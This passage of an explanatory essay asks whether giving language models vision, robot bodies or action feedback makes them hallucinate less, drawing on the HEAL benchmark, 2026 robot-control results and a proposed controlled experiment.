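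Much like the kitten that rode in the carousel, the language model did not act itself. It got better at keeping track of objects by training on written records of what a search program and randomly moving figures did. The results show that records of action can teach physical reasoning, but not that acting teaches more than reading about it. The main tests also didn't measure whether the models made fewer false statements about people, dates or anything else outside the house.

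Later projects had language models learn from their own actions. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Embodied Environment with Imperfect World Models* (Liu and Zhao, 2024), a language model explored simplified versions of a puzzle game and a driving simulator, compared its plans with earlier attempts, and turned the experience into training questions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Kai Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let language models try actions of their own in eight environments, including an online shop and a simulated household, and trained them to predict the result of each action. This comes close to learning from sensory prediction error, although much of the models' input was text. The training made them better at the tasks, including some unfamiliar ones, but task success doesn't measure how often a model invents facts about someone's life.

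Zhou and colleagues found in *ChatVLA* (2025) that training on robot data can also overwrite the links between images and words that a model has already learned. They reduced the loss by resuming image-and-text training once the model could control the robot, and by giving control and understanding partly separate weights. A robot model may therefore have less general knowledge than the model it started from, unless its developers take steps to prevent this.

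### Loading a dishwasher that isn't there

If contact with a scene kept a model truthful, we would expect it to notice impossible tasks. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving language models a household task and a list of the objects in the room, then asking for the goals a robot should achieve. In the hardest version, the room contained none of the objects the task required. For example, the task might be to put soap into a washing machine in a room with only a table and a plate, where the right response is to make no plan.

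Chakraborty and colleagues counted the objects in each plan and calculated the share that didn't exist in the room. They then had three of the models revise their plans, giving them either general guidance or feedback that named the invented objects.

| Model | Ordinary task | Impossible task | After general guidance | After feedback naming the objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 38.5% | 19.4% | 17.2% |
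| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 3.6% | 50.6% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

Feedback helped Chakraborty and colleagues' models, but didn't solve the problem. When it named the invented objects, the revised plans still mentioned 25 to 42 per cent of the missing objects the researchers checked for. After general guidance, the plans mentioned 55 to 61 per cent. Larger models weren't reliably better. On the impossible tasks, 36.8 per cent of the objects in GPT-4o's plans were invented, compared with 6.0 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 36.0 per cent when it reasoned first and 18.4 per cent when it didn't, which resembles the pattern in TruthfulVQA.

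A plan could also be wrong without inventing anything. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, produced a plan to turn on the shower. Another was asked to stroke a cat that wasn't there. Its response noted the cat's absence, then gave a plan to pick up some clothes.

The feedback in *HEAL* arrived in the prompt and didn't change the models' weights, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn from repeated failure. No robot carried out the plans either. A robot that reached for a missing dishwasher would touch nothing, and it could be trained on that failure. *HEAL* also suggests that a picture can help a model check a written description, though a picture alone worked less well than a list alone. In a small test whose instructions included a distracting object that wasn't in the room, Gemma-3-12B mentioned the object 36.7 per cent of the time with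 only a picture of the room, 33.0 per cent with only a written list and 24.1 per cent with both. The order was the same for two other models.

### Robots in November 2026

Models have improved quickly at controlling robots since those experiments. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, which the earlier model had never managed. Success rates rose from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked out metal brackets and placed them in the right containers with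 96 per cent success. Google did not disclose how many attempts that figure covers, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then was tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Practice changed the model's notes and code but not its weights, so Sutton's objection that language models stop learning once they are in use still applies.

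Language models are quickly getting better at controlling real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts across 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It could tie a knot, which no earlier model had managed, and spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index from a company that evaluates robot models, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

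These results suggest that a system which starts from language can acquire physical skill. They don't show that text alone is enough, because, as *Robot-Use Agents* notes, the systems people still call language models now handle much more than text. Performance also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. In tests before GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

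A model with a robot body may still learn by copying people, without the kind of feedback a child gets from reaching for a cup. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that a person typically steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns to copy the movements. This is supervised fine-tuning on movements instead of words. The designer had expected spreading peanut butter or inserting a key to require a sense of force, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both by sight alone.

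A robot test scores whether a bracket ends up in the right container, so it doesn't penalise a model for making false claims about other subjects. Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis's factual test, while Playground credits the recent jump in robot control to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. This comparison proves little because the companies train their models differently in many ways, but it gives no sign that models that are better at controlling robots hallucinate less.

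### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out what sight and action contribute, researchers would have to give copies of one pretrained model different feedback about the same simulated house. The following kinds of feedback would distinguish the main possibilities.

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Reader | Written descriptions of the house and records about it |
| Viewer | The same text, with pictures |
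| Actor | The same text, plus its own actions in the house, whose sensed results it learns to predict |
| Passenger | The same text, plus everything the actor did and sensed, without any choice of what to do |
| Rated | The same text, plus people's preferences between its answers |
| Checked | The same text, plus a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one |

The passenger corresponds to Held and Hein's second kitten. It gets the same data as the actor, so any difference between them must come from choosing the actions. Every copy would start with the same weights and train for the same number of steps. Researchers couldn't also match the amount of information, because a picture carries far more bits than a sentence, so they would need a second version of the reader that gets a written account of everything the pictures show. They would also need a third version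 that gets the facts in several forms, to test Kulshreshtha and colleagues' explanation.

All the copies would then answer the same questions in text. Some questions would be about things the actor could have sensed, such as which of two boxes is heavier, and some would test the same physics on objects that none of the copies had encountered. Others would be about facts found only in the records, such as who built the house, or facts that no copy could know, such as the builder's birthday. The researchers would count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

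If acting only provides information, the actor should do better than the passenger on the boxes but no better on the builder. If acting makes a model more truthful in general, the actor should also invent fewer birthdays than the passenger while getting as many of the recorded facts right. If penalizing wrong guesses is what matters, the checked copy should invent the fewest birthdays, even though it never touched a box. The last result is the most likely on the evidence so far.

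The test would need many questions. Suppose one copy answers 20 per cent of questions wrongly and another 18 per cent. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points if the two sets of errors are independent, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. With 10,000 questions each, the standard error is under 0.6 points. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because the random order of the training examples can make two copies differ.

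None of these experiments does all of this. Kulshreshtha and colleagues kept the facts constant but gave their model only text. Tu and colleagues compared the same text with and without pictures, but included no action. Xiang and colleagues trained a passenger but no actor to compare it with. The experiments that rewarded abstention measured factual errors carefully, but only in text-only models. A small model in a simple simulator would be enough for a first attempt, though larger models may already have learned from text much of what a small one would learn from the house.
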